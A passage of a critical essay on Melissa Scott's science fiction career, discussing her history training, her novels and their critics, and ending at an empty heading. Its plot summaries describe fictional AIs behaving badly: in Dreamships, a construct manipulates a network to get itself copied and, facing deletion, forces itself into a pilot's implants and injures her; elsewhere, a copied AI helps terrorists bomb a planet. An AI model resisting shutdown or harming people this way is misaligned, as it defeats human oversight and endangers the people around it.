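# Melissa Scott: the career of a historian who writes science fiction

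## Training in history and the first novels, 1960–1990

Melissa Scott (born 1960) is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy with a doctorate in history. She published her first novel in 1984 and is still writing, and since 2025 she has owned a small press, Candlemark and Gleam. Her early books are mostly space opera, adventure science fiction that ranges over many worlds, often with empires and starships. In the 1990s she turned to cyberpunk, science fiction about hackers, computer networks and implants, usually set in a near future ruled by corporations. She has also written tie-in novels, which are set in the world of a film or television series and authorized by the rights holder. In 1986 she won the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer (called the Astounding Award since 2019), which is voted on by members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon). She later won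 four Lambda Literary Awards, annual American prizes for the previous year's LGBTQ books, with a category for science fiction and fantasy. She also has four Spectrum Awards, which honor science fiction, fantasy and horror with positive LGBTQ content.

Scott discovered science fiction after breaking both bones of an arm in seventh-grade gym class in Little Rock, Arkansas. As she told it in *Melissa Scott* (1999), an interview in the science fiction trade magazine *Locus*, the accident left the gym teacher too frightened to want her back, and she became a library monitor instead. A librarian who saw her reading techno-thrillers handed her a Robert Heinlein novel, which she remembers as *Space Cadet*, though she isn't certain. When she ran out of books there, she went to the main library downtown. A local banker had endowed the À Son Goût Trust to buy that library the books he and everybody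 else liked to read, which he took to be westerns and science fiction. The library gave her an adult card when she was eleven.

Scott took a degree in history at Harvard in 1981 and, according to Ernest Dumas in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Melissa Elaine Scott (1960–)*, helped to produce a science fiction magazine there. She then entered the comparative history programme at Brandeis University. In *Melissa Scott*, an interview with the Odyssey Writing Workshop, she said that she began her first serious novel the summer after college and sold it about two years later. She was soon studying part-time and writing novels almost full-time. By the time she received her doctorate in 1992, Baen Books had published eight of her novels, including one written with her partner, Lisa A. Barnett.

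### The dissertation

According to StoryBundle, a site that sells e-book collections, the main title of Scott's dissertation was "The Victory of the Ancients". It is about how European soldiers looked to the Greeks and Romans for guidance on fighting with gunpowder weapons, above all the musket, when these were new. In *Interview with Melissa Scott (FINDERS)* (Thornton, 2019), Scott said that the ancient models gave tacticians "useful scaffolding" but also carried "inappropriate baggage".

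Scott's study traced how developing gun technology and tactical models borrowed from the ancients affected each other. Ancient writers on war described infantry who stood in ordered ranks and moved together on command, and an officer with several hundred musketeers needed that kind of order. But the ancient formations were designed for men with spears, swords and shields. An officer who copied them might unknowingly adopt assumptions about distance and depth that suited a spear but made little sense for a gun.

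In 2021 an interviewer for Odyssey Writing Workshop's *Guest Lecturer Melissa Scott* asked how this training had affected her fiction. Scott answered that she had been especially interested in how people in earlier periods conceptualized new technologies, and that this had left her with a lasting curiosity about material culture, the physical things a society makes and uses. She wants to know how a thing works, whether it is a system of magic, a faster-than-light drive or a city's transit network, and what it feels like to use. Then she asks what it means to the characters and how it shapes their society. She does most of this before she starts writing or very early in the first draft, because she finds a plot easier to build when she already has the significant details, and she says the world sets the limits of the story.

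This habit is more specific than ordinary research, through which a novelist can learn how a musket fires. Scott asks what the people holding the musket think it is, and what they get wrong because of what they first compared it to.

### Empires and alchemy

*The Game Beyond* (November 1984) begins after the death of an empress, the last of her line. Her will leaves the throne to her favourite, Keira Renault, whose family lost its titles in disgrace generations earlier. The empire's great houses have bred themselves for psychic powers, and by custom their nobles settle quarrels in simulated battles, which protects everyone else from real ones. Keira's own talent is for patterns. He has to defeat his rivals in simulated or real battle, marry a woman who could be a dangerous rival, and keep the empire from collapsing.

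Scott told Locus that the book was probably her response to *Dune*, Frank Herbert's novel of a feudal galactic empire, and to four years of social history. She was curious about how bureaucracies work and how a society with the French Revolution far in its past could come to have an aristocracy. She thought an aristocracy needed explaining, though many space operas include barons simply for colour. The breeding programme offers an explanation by making rank depend on an ability that only the nobles inherit.

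Critics have noticed the novel's parallels with Rome more than those with the French Revolution. John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia entry *Scott, Melissa*, writes that Scott handles the Roman analogies with considerable skill, though he notes that they had been familiar since Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories of the early 1950s. Liz Bourke, a reviewer with a doctorate in classics, called the book a very good debut in the online magazine Reactor, but found faults typical of a first novel: ragged pacing, some unclear motives, and an overambitious ending.

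The Silence Leigh trilogy, also known as *The Roads of Heaven*, is odder and better known. It opens with *Five-Twelfths of Heaven* (1985), continues a year later with *Silence in Solitude* and ends with *The Empress of Earth* (1987). Its starships fly by alchemy, and the critic Bogi Takács explained how in a review for Reactor. Each ship has a keel of exceptionally pure material. Musical tones of the right frequency make the keel resonate, which lifts the ship out of ordinary space into a region that pilots call purgatory. There it climbs towards heaven, never quite arrives (hence the title of the first book), and comes down at its destination. Pilots steer by reading symbolic images that appear around the ship. The pilot's mind supplies the images, but they are interpretations of something real, and where two systems of symbols compete, a pilot may see both sets at once.

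Scott draws here on Hermetic learning, the tradition of alchemy, astrology and magic named after the legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus. The upward journey away from base matter also resembles Neoplatonism, a philosophy of late antiquity in which the soul rises from the material world towards a single perfect source. Scott makes this science fiction by treating the old doctrine as engineering. The vibrations of machines spoil the music that drives the magic, so the people of this future write a great deal by hand and rely on awkward compromises between the two technologies. The pilots arguably resemble the musketeers, because they too use an inherited set of pictures to manage a power they only partly understand, and the choice of pictures affects what they can do.

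The heroine, Silence, is a pilot in a region where an expanding empire, the Hegemony, is stripping women of their rights. When her grandfather dies, her uncle cheats her out of the ship she should have inherited. She escapes through a marriage of convenience to the two men who crew the *Sun-Treader*, because one of them has a citizenship that his spouses can share. Attraction among the three grows slowly, over more than one volume. Nicoll writes in *side quest* that Silence begins the second book as a Hermetic student and wanted criminal and ends it as a spy. According to EBSCO's *The Roads of Heaven by Melissa Scott*, the plot of the trilogy centers on the Hegemony's blockade of Earth, the lost home world, and her attempt to break it.

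Clute thinks the main weakness is the feminism. Scott tries to fit feminist arguments into a traditional kind of adventure, he writes, "without seeming to think their implications through in that context". He does not say which implications he means. Takács, who enjoyed the first book very much, made what may be a version of the same complaint, that the restrictions on women's dress and rights have no religion or other ideology behind them, so the reader cannot tell what sustains the system. (Takács had not yet finished the second volume and allowed that an explanation might come.) This would be a small matter in most space operas, but it is more serious here because Scott wanted to know where an aristocracy comes from and, in these books, can explain how engine noise affects a spell. Clute praises the echoes of old Earth that enrich a routine form, the force of the characters' longing to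 find the planet, and the ironies that follow when they do.

### The Campbell Award

Scott won the Campbell Award in 1986, her last year of eligibility, against a field that included Carl Sagan, Guy Gavriel Kay and Tad Williams. SF Encyclopedia's *John W Campbell Award*, by Peter Nicholls and his co-editors, explains that fans choose the winner, the award is presented at the Worldcon during the Hugo Awards ceremony, and new authors are eligible for only two years. Scott's two years began with *The Game Beyond* in late 1984. She was a finalist in 1985 but lost to Lucius Shepard, according to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Hugo Awards 1985*.

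She won at the 1986 Hugo Awards ceremony in Atlanta. She told Thornton that she had thought her chances were fifty-fifty at best and had bought an inexpensive dress for the occasion. At three the next morning she was still too excited to sleep and was drinking champagne in the Marriott's elevators.

The award is not given for a particular book, so Dumas is strictly mistaken in writing that *Five-Twelfths of Heaven* won Scott the prize. Clute is more careful and says that she won "at least in part" for that novel, but he wrongly dates it to 1986, which would put it outside the two calendar years, 1984 and 1985, whose new writers were eligible. The Locus index of science fiction books lists the Baen paperback under April 1985, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1986* includes it among the novels of 1985. Scott also gives 1985 on her website's page for the book, *Five-Twelfths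 of Heaven*. With the correct date, Clute's guess about the voters seems sound, because Scott lost with one novel to her name and won a year later with two.

### Alexander, Orestes and the interstellar railway

*A Choice of Destinies* (June 1986) is an alternate history, a story about what might have followed if a past event had gone differently. On Scott's web page for the novel, Alexander the Great heeds a seer and turns towards Italy instead of marching into India. In the fuller synopsis on Worlds Without End, a revolt in Greece, more serious than the one King Agis of Sparta really led, forces him home, and with India out of reach he looks west to Rome and Carthage.

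The Roman historian Livy considered whether Alexander could have beaten Rome around 35 to 30 BCE and decided, patriotically, that Rome would have won. The bibliography Uchronia, under *Livy (Titus Livius). Ab urbe condita*, suggests that his digression may be the oldest alternate history. Livy imagined an Alexander who lived longer, whereas Scott changes events some years before his death, so that he comes west as a younger man after a different set of wars. This is the early novel closest to her dissertation, because in it the Greek and Roman soldiers whom early modern tacticians studied as models fight each other. A recommendation on Shepherd, a site where authors pick favourite books, praises her grasp of military manoeuvre and politics but finds the characters thin.

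Scott told Thornton that *The Kindly Ones* (September 1987) began with the idea of a society that punishes most crimes with social "death", which led her to the *Oresteia*, the trilogy that Aeschylus staged in Athens in 458 BCE. Clytemnestra murders her husband Agamemnon, their son Orestes kills her in revenge, and the Furies hunt him until a court takes over the judgment. "The Kindly Ones" is a polite name for the Furies, and Scott thought a euphemism suited a people whose rigid manners hide growing violence.

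Her setting is two cold moons, Orestes and Electra, which circle a planet named Agamemnon. Bourke describes the system in Reactor's *Sleeps With Monsters* (2018). The first colonists crashed there and survived by enforcing a severe code, with death as the penalty for every breach. Life has since grown easier, and most offenders now become "ghosts". They stay in the same cities, but the living, even their families, must act as if they were not there, and only an official medium may speak to them. A third class of people has opted out of the code. They can talk to both sides, but they lose their families' protection and face a good deal of contempt. Then trade and outside contact upset the economy, and old tensions grow into a feud and then a war. The leading families bend the code to suit themselves, which lets an army of ghosts use it too.

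The social order here has the history that Takács found lacking in the Hegemony: its code arose in an emergency and outlasted it. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *Masks and moons* (2010), thought the book had the complexity of history, which fiction seldom achieves. She particularly liked the theatre. The moons' own revenge plays and the heroic films from other worlds give people rival ideas of how to behave in a crisis. This is also the dissertation's theme, with plays in place of tactical manuals. Clute is less enthusiastic, saying only that Scott depicts a cruelly rigid society competently.

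One of the narrators, the medium Trey Maturin, never reveals a gender. Walton had read the novel twice before she noticed. She thinks this is because the line between living and dead matters so much on these moons that gender barely registers. Bourke calls Trey "he" throughout her review, which perhaps shows how well the device works.

Jim Baen, the head of Baen Books, told Scott that an early version of the story felt too low-tech and suggested spreading it over three planets. She agreed that it felt too low-tech but thought three planets would stretch it too thin, so she moved it to the moons of a gas giant. That gave her long days and nights, a midday eclipse and earthquakes, she recalled in the earlier of her Odyssey Writing Workshop interviews.

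*Mighty Good Road* (May 1990) has no ancient model. It takes its title from a phrase in the American railroad song "Rock Island Line", and its characters travel between the stars by train. Gwynne Heikki, who runs a salvage company, takes a contract to recover cargo from an airship that crashed on the planet where she grew up. Vicious, nearly intelligent animals live in the wilderness there, and her employers have not told her everything. Scott's training as a historian shows in a small way in the opening chapters, when Heikki reads through a file of press cuttings. The file includes a lurid local story about a salvage firm that broke its contract and a bland company notice that the dispute is over. Comparing the two, Heikki concludes that somebody has left something out.

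Heikki is also Scott's first lesbian protagonist, in a long and happy relationship with her business partner. *The Game Beyond* had no openly queer characters, and in *The Kindly Ones* two women are plainly lovers, though Scott never quite says so. In *Mighty Good Road* everyone knows about the couple and nobody objects. Scott (2018), in *Melissa Scott's LGBT+ Storybundle Offering*, recalled that this had seemed "a radical act of imagination". She had wanted to know what a queer woman would be like if nobody had ever oppressed her as a woman or as a lesbian, which applies the method of alternate history to a society rather than a campaign. By Scott's account, readers in 1990 found it hard to see past the heroine's sexuality to the adventure, but she is firm that Baen did not drop her over it. Her editor there, Betsy Mitchell, had moved on, and Tor, a larger house, had made an offer for her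 next novel, *Dreamships*, that Baen would not match.

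## Novels about who counts as a person, 1992–1998

In *Dreaming Metal Author, Melissa Scott*, Scott told Lauren (2016) that she thinks one theme runs through all her books: "who gets to be considered a person?" *The Kindly Ones* fits this theme, with its ghosts who walk about the city though the law counts them dead. In the 1990s she asked the question about starship computers, people whose sex has no name in their planet's law, and a dead prophet's recorded mind. She also told Lauren that she came out in the 1980s among people who used masks and personas, partly to protect themselves and partly for the pleasure of doing it well, and that her work still draws on that world. In *Dreamships* and its sequel, characters have to judge whether something that acts convincingly like a person is one.

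### Manfred

*Dreamships* (June 1992) is set on Persephone, a planet so hot that people live in an underground city, with the richest on the lowest levels. In Reactor, Bourke described its classes as wealthy "underworlders", fairly prosperous "midworlders", then "yanquis", and last "coolies", who have the fewest rights. ("Coolie" is an old term for indentured Asian labourers and has long been an insult.) A narrator explains in the opening pages of the sequel, *Dreaming Metal*, excerpted on StoryBundle, that most coolies are contract labourers from the planet Freya and not citizens. Many are deaf, according to readers' reviews of *Dreamships* on Goodreads, and in the sequel even a yanqui musician slips into sign language halfway through a spoken remark.

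Reverdy Jian is a freelance pilot. Publishers Weekly's review of *Dreamships* explains that a ship travelling faster than light passes into another kind of space, which its equipment translates into a virtual landscape of the pilot's choice. Jian steers through the landscape, rather as Silence Leigh steered by symbolic images, with help from a program called a Spelvin construct. (The name presumably comes from George Spelvin, which American theatre programmes traditionally print for an actor who doesn't want to be listed.) An organisation called Dreampeace wants legal rights for any construct that turns out to be a true AI, meaning a person and not only an imitation of one, but nobody has yet proved that such a construct exists.

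Meredalia Mitexi, a rich programmer, hires Jian and her partners, Imre Vaughn and a man known as Red, to fly a lavish custom-built ship to the planet Refuge. They are to bring back her brother Venya, an almost legendary designer of constructs. According to the Kirkus review of *Dreamships*, Venya vanished soon after he claimed to have created a true AI and his employer, Kagami Ltd., suppressed the claim. He also designed the ship's construct, Manfred.

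Jian comes to think that Manfred is a person, mainly from working with it. It is far more sophisticated than any construct she has flown with, and it follows people around the ship and chats with them. Its designer, Venya, is well placed to judge, and he says he has built a mind. One of Jian's crew thinks sentient AI is impossible. Meredalia, who programs constructs herself, doesn't believe Manfred is sentient either, but she has money at stake because she plans to hand it over to Kagami. SF Reviews' *Dreamships* (2022) adds that she wants Venya, her brother, to cut the program back first so that it can never become conscious, which makes little sense unless she thinks it might. Venya also has a stake in the question. The jacket copy in Risingshadow's *Dreamships* makes him a founder of Dreampeace, a movement for the rights of thinking machines, and its case would be much stronger if such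 a machine existed.

*Book Review of Dreamships* (2005), on a University of Maryland astronomy site, describes the rest of the plot. On the way home Venya sabotages the ship, stranding it outside ordinary space, and eventually kills himself, apparently hoping to save Manfred from destruction. The crew find a way back to Persephone, and Jian makes a copy of Manfred for herself. The news sets off riots between supporters of AI rights and unionised workers who want human rights dealt with first. Meanwhile, Manfred manipulates the local network until somebody downloads it and gives it to Jian, and it eventually reaches the activists. Jian takes her own copy to Lyardin, another brilliant programmer. Although the copy is imperfect, Lyardin can examine enough of it to conclude that Manfred is not intelligent. Venya programmed it to act intelligent to help the movement. Facing deletion, the original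 Manfred tries to download itself into Jian's implants. The attempt fails and injures her so badly that she will need artificial eyes.

Lyardin, a programmer, settles by analysis the question Jian could not settle by talking to Manfred. The Maryland reviewer was surprised that everyone takes Lyardin's word without asking for a second opinion, and the reviewer has a point. Lyardin had a damaged copy, and Venya's motives explain why Manfred acts like a person without quite proving that it is only acting. Manfred's efforts to save itself are weak evidence that it is a person, since a program designed to pass for one would presumably be designed to resist deletion. Within the story, though, Lyardin's verdict stands, and the narrator of the sequel's opening says that Manfred "was proved to be just another construct". Clute is looser in SF Encyclopedia, where he counts *Burning Bright* (1993) as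 part of the same sequence. He says that *Dreamships* examines "a sentience slaved to travel the stars", which is what Dreampeace hoped Manfred was but Lyardin denied.

Early reviewers liked the ideas better than the story. Kirkus Reviews found Scott's treatment of AI "rare and refreshing", and Publishers Weekly thought the plot too thin for the book's length but forgave the padding because it found the imagined future so convincing. SF Reviews, which hated the book, complained that Jian makes up her mind about Manfred on "remarkably sparse evidence". She does, and she turns out to be wrong, so her hasty judgment may be part of the plot rather than a flaw in it. The Maryland reviewer objects more persuasively that hardly anyone would turn violent over the rights of beings that might never exist. The rioters on the other side are more believable because they already have a grievance.

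### Celeste

*Dreaming Metal* (July 1997) begins five years after the Manfred Riots. Jian returns as one of three main characters. The others are Celinde Fortune, a stage conjurer who works with humanlike automata, and her cousin Fanning Jones, who plays in Fire/Work, a band that mixes coolies and yanquis. In the opening scene they hear that a gunman has shot Micki Tantai, a coolie star. Tantai was one of the few coolies who favoured rights for machines. He kept his distance from Dreampeace but argued that machines and coolies had the same cause. Suspicion falls on Realpeace, an organisation that claims to speak for coolies and disapproves of cultural mixing. Its leaders want a return to the homeworld as well as rights on Persephone, and they always appear in traditional Freyan dress, which even the oldest coolies had given up before the riots.

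In Kirkus Reviews' account of *Dreaming Metal*, Celinde needs a more powerful construct for her act. She turns to Fanning, who knows Jian, and Jian wants to sell a construct that makes her uneasy. Celinde links it to her existing equipment, and it asks for a name. Named Celeste, it loves music and jams with the band Fire/Work. Realpeace learns of this and sets fire to the theatre. Celeste saves the day and then, with Celinde's blessing, joins the band.

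Nobody designed Celeste to be a person or to pass for one. The strongest reason to distrust Manfred was Venya's politics, but Celinde has almost no politics and wanted a better magic act. A blog review, *Dreaming Metal* (2013), includes the idea that a machine mind might develop by accident among several questions to which Scott gives intriguing but never definitive answers. Celeste's case is also far more private than Manfred's, which activists wanted to use to establish a legal principle. Celeste acquires a name, some friends and an evening occupation.

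Bourke enjoyed *Dreamships* a lot and this book even more. She thought the theatre made the problem of Celeste more poignant, because conjurers make people see things that aren't there, and Celinde and her friends have to ask whether they are now doing this to themselves. If Celeste is real, Bourke adds, they must also work out what they owe her. Kirkus Reviews was less enthusiastic, calling the novel solid but long-winded, and found it hard to understand what the terrorists were so angry about.

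### Rights for machines and for people

Scott explains the anger in the first few pages. Political coolies are certain that if Manfred had been a true AI, Dreampeace would have won full rights for it, and that they would then have had fewer rights than the constructs. The Publishers Weekly review of *Dreaming Metal* (1997) gives a more practical motive: Realpeace regards anything resembling AI as a threat to labourers' livelihoods. The review also compares Scott with the Isaac Asimov of the early robot stories and says she understands better than he did how new technology affects working-class people.

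In 2019 Thornton asked Scott about AI rights, and her answer described the idea behind the two novels in general terms. She said science fiction had dealt with the subject quite often, and even earlier with the rights of apes genetically altered to be intelligent. She didn't think there was "a whole lot of debate left". People vaguely agree, she said, that a being past a certain threshold, generally one of intelligence, ought to count as a person, though they will go on arguing furiously about where the threshold lies. She was interested in a world where an AI is obviously a person and some human beings, who are just as obviously people, lack the rights the AI would get. She was talking about fiction, and she does not appear to have said publicly what she thinks of today's AI systems.

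*Dreamships* fits this account only in part. Manfred is not obviously a person, and much of the plot concerns whether a given program counts as one, a question Scott passes over quickly. Once Lyardin has answered it, no AI is left to claim rights. The human half of the argument holds up better, since the workers riot before anyone knows what Manfred is. One Goodreads reader calls the AI a mere foil for the class politics and says that Scott raises the nature of consciousness without addressing it. This is a little harsh, given Lyardin's examination, but Scott herself later emphasized the politics too. *Dreaming Metal* comes closer to her description. Celeste behaves like a person though nobody rigged her to, and the coolies around her are still not citizens. But the outcome is personal. A conjurer lets her construct go and a band takes it in, which leaves the legal position of other constructs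 largely unchanged.

The coolies' situation also exposes a weakness in Dreampeace's plan, which assumes that a program will gain rights once somebody proves it is a person. Nobody on Persephone seriously doubts that coolies are people, yet they lack full rights because they came as contract labour and those rights belong to citizens. Realpeace concludes that a victory for the machines would be a defeat for coolies, while Tantai concluded from the same facts that both groups needed the same change. Tantai's argument seems stronger, since a government can give machines rights without taking any from labourers, though coolies might well resent a movement that worked so hard for a hypothetical being while they went without. Scott probably leans towards Tantai's view too. Celeste finds a home in a band that includes coolies, and a Booklist review quoted on the StoryBundle page credits Scott with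 linking machine rights to "the rights of any aggrieved minority".

### Five sexes or two

Between the two Persephone novels, Scott published *Shadow Man* (July 1995), which later won both a Lambda and a Spectrum Award. In the novel, people take a drug called hyperlumin to cope with the physical effects of faster-than-light travel. Cheryl Morgan explains in "Shadow Man" that the drug causes mutations, and that intersex births rise until intersex people make up more than half the population. Most human worlds recognise five sexes: women, men, "herms", who have both testes and ovaries, and two intermediate sexes called "mems" and "fems". Each has its own pronouns and stereotyped social role, according to Publishers Weekly's "Shadow Man". On Hara, the hero's planet, only male and female are legal. About a quarter of Harans are what locals call "odd-bodied", and they must choose to live as male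 or female.

Warreven is a Haran herm who has chosen to be legally a man. The Kirkus Reviews notice of *Shadow Man* (1995) says that he earlier refused to become a woman in order to marry Tendlathe, the heir to a position of power. He is a legal advocate for his clan. Scott alternates between his point of view and that of Mhyre Tatian, a man from another world who employs a key witness. According to Ian Sales's review on *It Doesn't Have To Be Right…*, the trouble starts when Warreven offers Tatian the clan's entire surplus in return for the employee's testimony. Traditionalists respond by attacking Modernists and the odd-bodied. By the end, according to Kirkus, Warreven has found the means to begin a slow revolution that will eventually topple Tendlathe and free Harans to live as what they are.

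Scott told Thornton that the book began when she came across an article by the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, who argued for recognising more than two genders and proposed a broad classification. This was almost certainly "The Five Sexes" (1993), in which Fausto-Sterling added herms, merms and ferms to male and female. Scott kept "herms" and changed the other two to "mems" and "fems". She then read some of Fausto-Sterling's sources, including a study of intersex people from the 1920s and 1930s, before plastic surgery was an option. She found that many of the people interviewed for it were happy with their bodies and did not want to change them.

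The other book she mentioned was Martine Rothblatt's *The Apartheid of Sex* (1995). Rothblatt wanted to abolish gender as a social category and divide people only when some purpose required it, so that athletes, for example, would compete by height and weight. Fausto-Sterling wanted more categories, and *Shadow Man* is much closer to her view. Rothblatt's book came out in the same year as the novel, so it can hardly have shaped the early drafts.

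By 2019 Scott considered all these ideas "thoroughly outdated", and *Shadow Man* too "in some ways", though they had been cutting edge at the time. She did not elaborate, but one likely problem is that the novel's more liberal worlds still assign people a social role based on their anatomy, just with more roles available. In 2000 Fausto-Sterling accepted a similar criticism of her own scheme, agreeing that it had put too much weight on genitals.

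Kirkus Reviews thought that Scott herself sometimes lost track of her five sexes, and found the invented pronouns pretentious and the plot "all but imperceptible". It still judged the society persuasive and the book a worthwhile attempt at a serious subject. *Abject Creatures in All the Worlds of Men*, a master's thesis (Polk, 2018), discusses *Shadow Man* alongside fiction by Ursula K. Le Guin, Octavia Butler and Ian McDonald, and finds a troubling trend in the genre, the "rejection of humanity" for people of atypical gender. That would be a serious failure for a writer whose declared theme is personhood. In the plot, at least, the rejection comes from Haran law and from Tendlathe's side, and Scott's sympathies are with Warreven. But his people do not get their freedom within the book, and it does not show a herm living as one on Hara.

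### A god in many copies

*The Shapes of Their Hearts* (June 1998) has another planet with strict views about bodies. Reviewers call it Eden, though Scott, in *The Shapes of their Hearts*, a page on her website, calls it Idun. Its priests take guidance from the Memoriant, an AI that incorporates the recorded mind of their prophet, Gabril Aurik. His followers, the Children, believe that cloning, genetic manipulation and faster-than-light travel corrupt people, and by one of their many competing revelations they may convert the rest of humanity by force. Other worlds blockade the planet to keep anything resembling an AI from leaving. A copy of the Memoriant gets out all the same and helps terrorists to carry out a bombing on the planet Jericho, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Shapes of Their Hearts*. (Scott wrote about dangerous AIs again twenty years later, in *Finders*, and *Fallen*.)

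A rich survivor of the bombing hires Anton Tso to steal another copy. Tso is a clone, and the believers he has to deal with loathe clones, though they revere a machine. The coolies of Persephone feared something similar. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Shapes of Their Hearts*, the local Theologians trap Tso in virtual space, and his genetically modified bodyguard, Renli DaSilva, has to get him out with local help. The rescuers find signs that the Memoriant is not the only AI in the port's computer systems.

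Scott told Locus in 1999 that the novel "took an abrupt right turn halfway through", which her books did not normally do. It became philosophical and religious, and it brought in biological robots as well as artificial intelligence, so she had to ask where to draw the line on what counts as human. She was also curious about how a traditional religion would adapt to such a universe, and how it would affect people who believed in it by choice or by birth. On her website she says that Tso must stop the terrorism without killing God, who exists in many copies. Bourke, in Reactor, found the book fast-paced and ambitious and enjoyed it a lot, but she did not think its religious side entirely worked.

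## Novels about computer networks, and the Lambda awards, 1993–2000

While Scott was exploring which machines might be people, she also wrote four novels built around computer networks. She portrays the network as a game in *Burning Bright*, a frontier in *Trouble and Her Friends*, a wilderness in *Night Sky Mine* and a kind of music in *The Jazz*.

The approach goes back to her dissertation on the musket. She told Thornton that almost from the beginning people imagined the internet as a place, though they could equally well have pictured an intricately joined text, a conversation or a symphony. They also talked about programming as magic, with coding wizards, daemons, and industry leaders who were gods or demigods. Scott thinks this language describes fairly well how it feels to point and click on words that make things happen. She also thinks it has effects, and doubts that the major players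 in the big technology companies would have the same social power if the public didn't see them as sorcerers. Money and market share must explain a good deal of that power too. The idea is still useful to a novelist, who can give a society one picture of its network and then work out how that picture would affect people's behavior.

### The Game

*Burning Bright* (1993) is named after a planet on the trade routes between human space and the empire of the hsai, an alien people. The planet is the home of the Game, a role-playing game with followers on many worlds. Players take stock characters through scenarios that other players have written. Quinn Lioe, a starship pilot known for writing good scenarios, arrives with a ship in need of repairs and plans to play while she waits, but she gets caught up in a political intrigue along with Ransome, an artist who was once a star of the Game.

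Clute's entry in the SF Encyclopedia calls the Game a massively multiplayer online role-playing game, a term that came into use some years after the novel. He says little else about the book except that Scott evokes the planet colourfully. Text-based multiplayer games already existed in 1993, but few people outside universities and hobbyist circles had seen one.

People in a game take on roles that they can drop, and nothing they do in it is supposed to count. The planet's politicians and merchants also play parts, but with real consequences, so Lioe's skill at seeing where a scenario is going becomes useful outside the Game and also makes her a target. Scott had used a similar idea in *The Game Beyond*, whose nobles settle real quarrels in simulated battles. Everyone in that novel knows that the simulation has consequences, but Lioe has to find out that the Game does.

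### The closing of the frontier

In *Trouble and Her Friends* (1994), Scott used the already common metaphor of the internet as a frontier. After federal raids on hackers in 1990, campaigners for civil liberties online had named their new organisation the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the cyberpunk novelist Bruce Sterling subtitled his 1992 book about the raids *Law and Disorder on the Electronic Frontier*. Scott told Thornton that her novel examines the unintended consequences of treating the internet as the Wild West, one of which is that frontiers close.

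India Carless, known online as Trouble, and her lover, Cerise, are hackers in a near-future United States. When Congress passes Evans-Tindale, a law that brings the networks under control, Trouble foresees the consequences and leaves without telling Cerise. Three years later, both have given up illegal hacking. Trouble runs a small network for an artists' cooperative, and Cerise works in corporate security. Then somebody begins breaking into systems under Trouble's name. The real Trouble is the obvious suspect, and Cerise's employer wants the culprit caught. The two women, who have not forgiven each other, set off across the country to find the impostor. The trail leads to Seahaven, the name of both a lawless virtual town ruled by somebody called the Mayor and a shabby real town by the sea.

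This is the old Western plot of the retired gunfighter who has to ride out once more, and Tor's jacket copy advertised it as one. The plot suits a network because a gunfighter relies partly on his reputation, and a hacker whom most people have never seen relies even more on hers, which is why stealing her name does so much damage. The frontier is also a flattering comparison for hackers, who can think of themselves as free people in open country. But the law always arrives in the end in Westerns, so anyone who accepts the comparison has partly accepted the law too, and both of Scott's outlaws are already guarding other people's property by the time the story gets going.

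### The brainworm

Trouble and Cerise have an implant called a brainworm. Simpler connections show the network as images and symbols, but the brainworm turns data into sensations throughout the body, so a user can feel her way through a system and respond almost by reflex. It is faster but more dangerous, because the implant itself carries a risk and the sensations can hurt her.

Many longtime users of the network hate the brainworm, and Scott suggests in one passage that this is because it gives new value to the skills of the body and requires a person to accept being vulnerable. Those who take the risk are mostly women, people of colour and gay people, whom the rest of society already regards as "trapped by the body". A straight white man can more easily think of himself as a mind that happens to have a body, and he may have more to lose by giving up that view of himself.

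Scott's hackers experience the network through their bodies, which reverses a convention of cyberpunk. The hero of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the novel that did most to define the genre, is a "console cowboy" who calls the body meat and feels exiled when he has to live in it.

Thornton suggested to Scott that queer culture flourishes in the cyberspace of *Trouble* until the government and big corporations regulate it. Scott agreed only in part, saying that the queer characters are the ones who meet in real life and that this is one of their strengths. Their opponents can disappear into the network because nobody has stigmatised them as queer, or for not being white or male. The queer hackers have had less chance to disappear, and so more reason to find each other in person. They can use those connections against people who know one another only online. The connections presumably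 also help when someone steals a hacker's name, because a friend who knows her has some way of judging whether the latest break-in is hers.

Looking back in 2019, Scott was less convinced that outside control was the main danger. She said she was "not sure" that regulation by governments or corporations was what kept communities from flourishing online. She couldn't help thinking that the social norms people had allowed to develop there were also responsible. The frontier metaphor makes the effect of those norms hard to see, because it places the threat outside the settlement, in the law and the railway company, and draws little attention to how the settlers treat each other.

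### "Too gay"

Scott told Locus in 1999 that critics often accused her near-future fiction of really being about the present, and that some had found *Trouble* "too gay", a cool cyberpunk story into which she had dropped "all this weird politics". She replied that science fiction let her go further than realism in both directions. She could show a world where being gay was not an issue, and consider how odd it would be without an identity so crucial to her. She could also show a worse world. Science fiction, she said, also let readers who were afraid of the subject tell themselves that the story was not about them or their own time.

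That defence suits *Mighty Good Road*, where nobody minds about Heikki's partner, better than it suits *Trouble*. A novel about American hackers a few decades from now, with the prejudices of 1994 largely intact, does not give a nervous reader much distance. A stronger defence of *Trouble* is that its plot depends on its politics. Without the politics, Scott would need another reason why some hackers accept the brainworm and others despise it, and another reason why the heroines have allies they can trust offline.

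Clute objects instead that the novel "breaks no new ground", though he adds that it covers cyberpunk territory very competently and that Trouble is an attractive protagonist. He is right about the equipment. By 1994 implants, virtual reality and corporate security programs had been standard in cyberpunk for a decade. Scott was also not the first woman to use them for feminist purposes, since Pat Cadigan's *Synners* and Marge Piercy's *He, She and It* both came out in 1991.

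Scholars of the period were more interested in who was using the technology. In a 1992 essay in *Science Fiction Studies*, Nicola Nixon argued that cyberpunk was much less revolutionary than its admirers believed. She wrote that its hackers were very traditional cowboys, who proved their manhood by penetrating a cyberspace that its writers described in feminine terms, and that the movement had played down its debt to the feminist science fiction of the 1970s. Karen Cadora's "Feminist Cyberpunk", published in the same journal in 1995, argued that women writers were combining the genre's conventions with the political awareness of feminist science fiction, and that the result was still vital when many critics had pronounced cyberpunk dead. Thomas Foster's 1997 article on feminist and lesbian rewritings of cyberpunk took its title, "Trapped by the Body", from Scott's passage about the brainworm.

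Read alongside Nixon's essay, *Trouble* looks more original than Clute allows. Scott keeps the cowboys but makes them two women who used to be lovers, and she turns the body, which Gibson's hero despises, into an advantage. The jury of the James Tiptree Jr. Award (now the Otherwise Award), for science fiction and fantasy that explores gender, seems to have thought so too. According to the Locus foundation's awards database, it put *Trouble* on its short list, while *Burning Bright* and even *Shadow Man*, with its five sexes, reached only the long list. Clute's verdict is fair to the novel's speculation about computers, but not to its treatment of the people who use them.

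### Writing without translation

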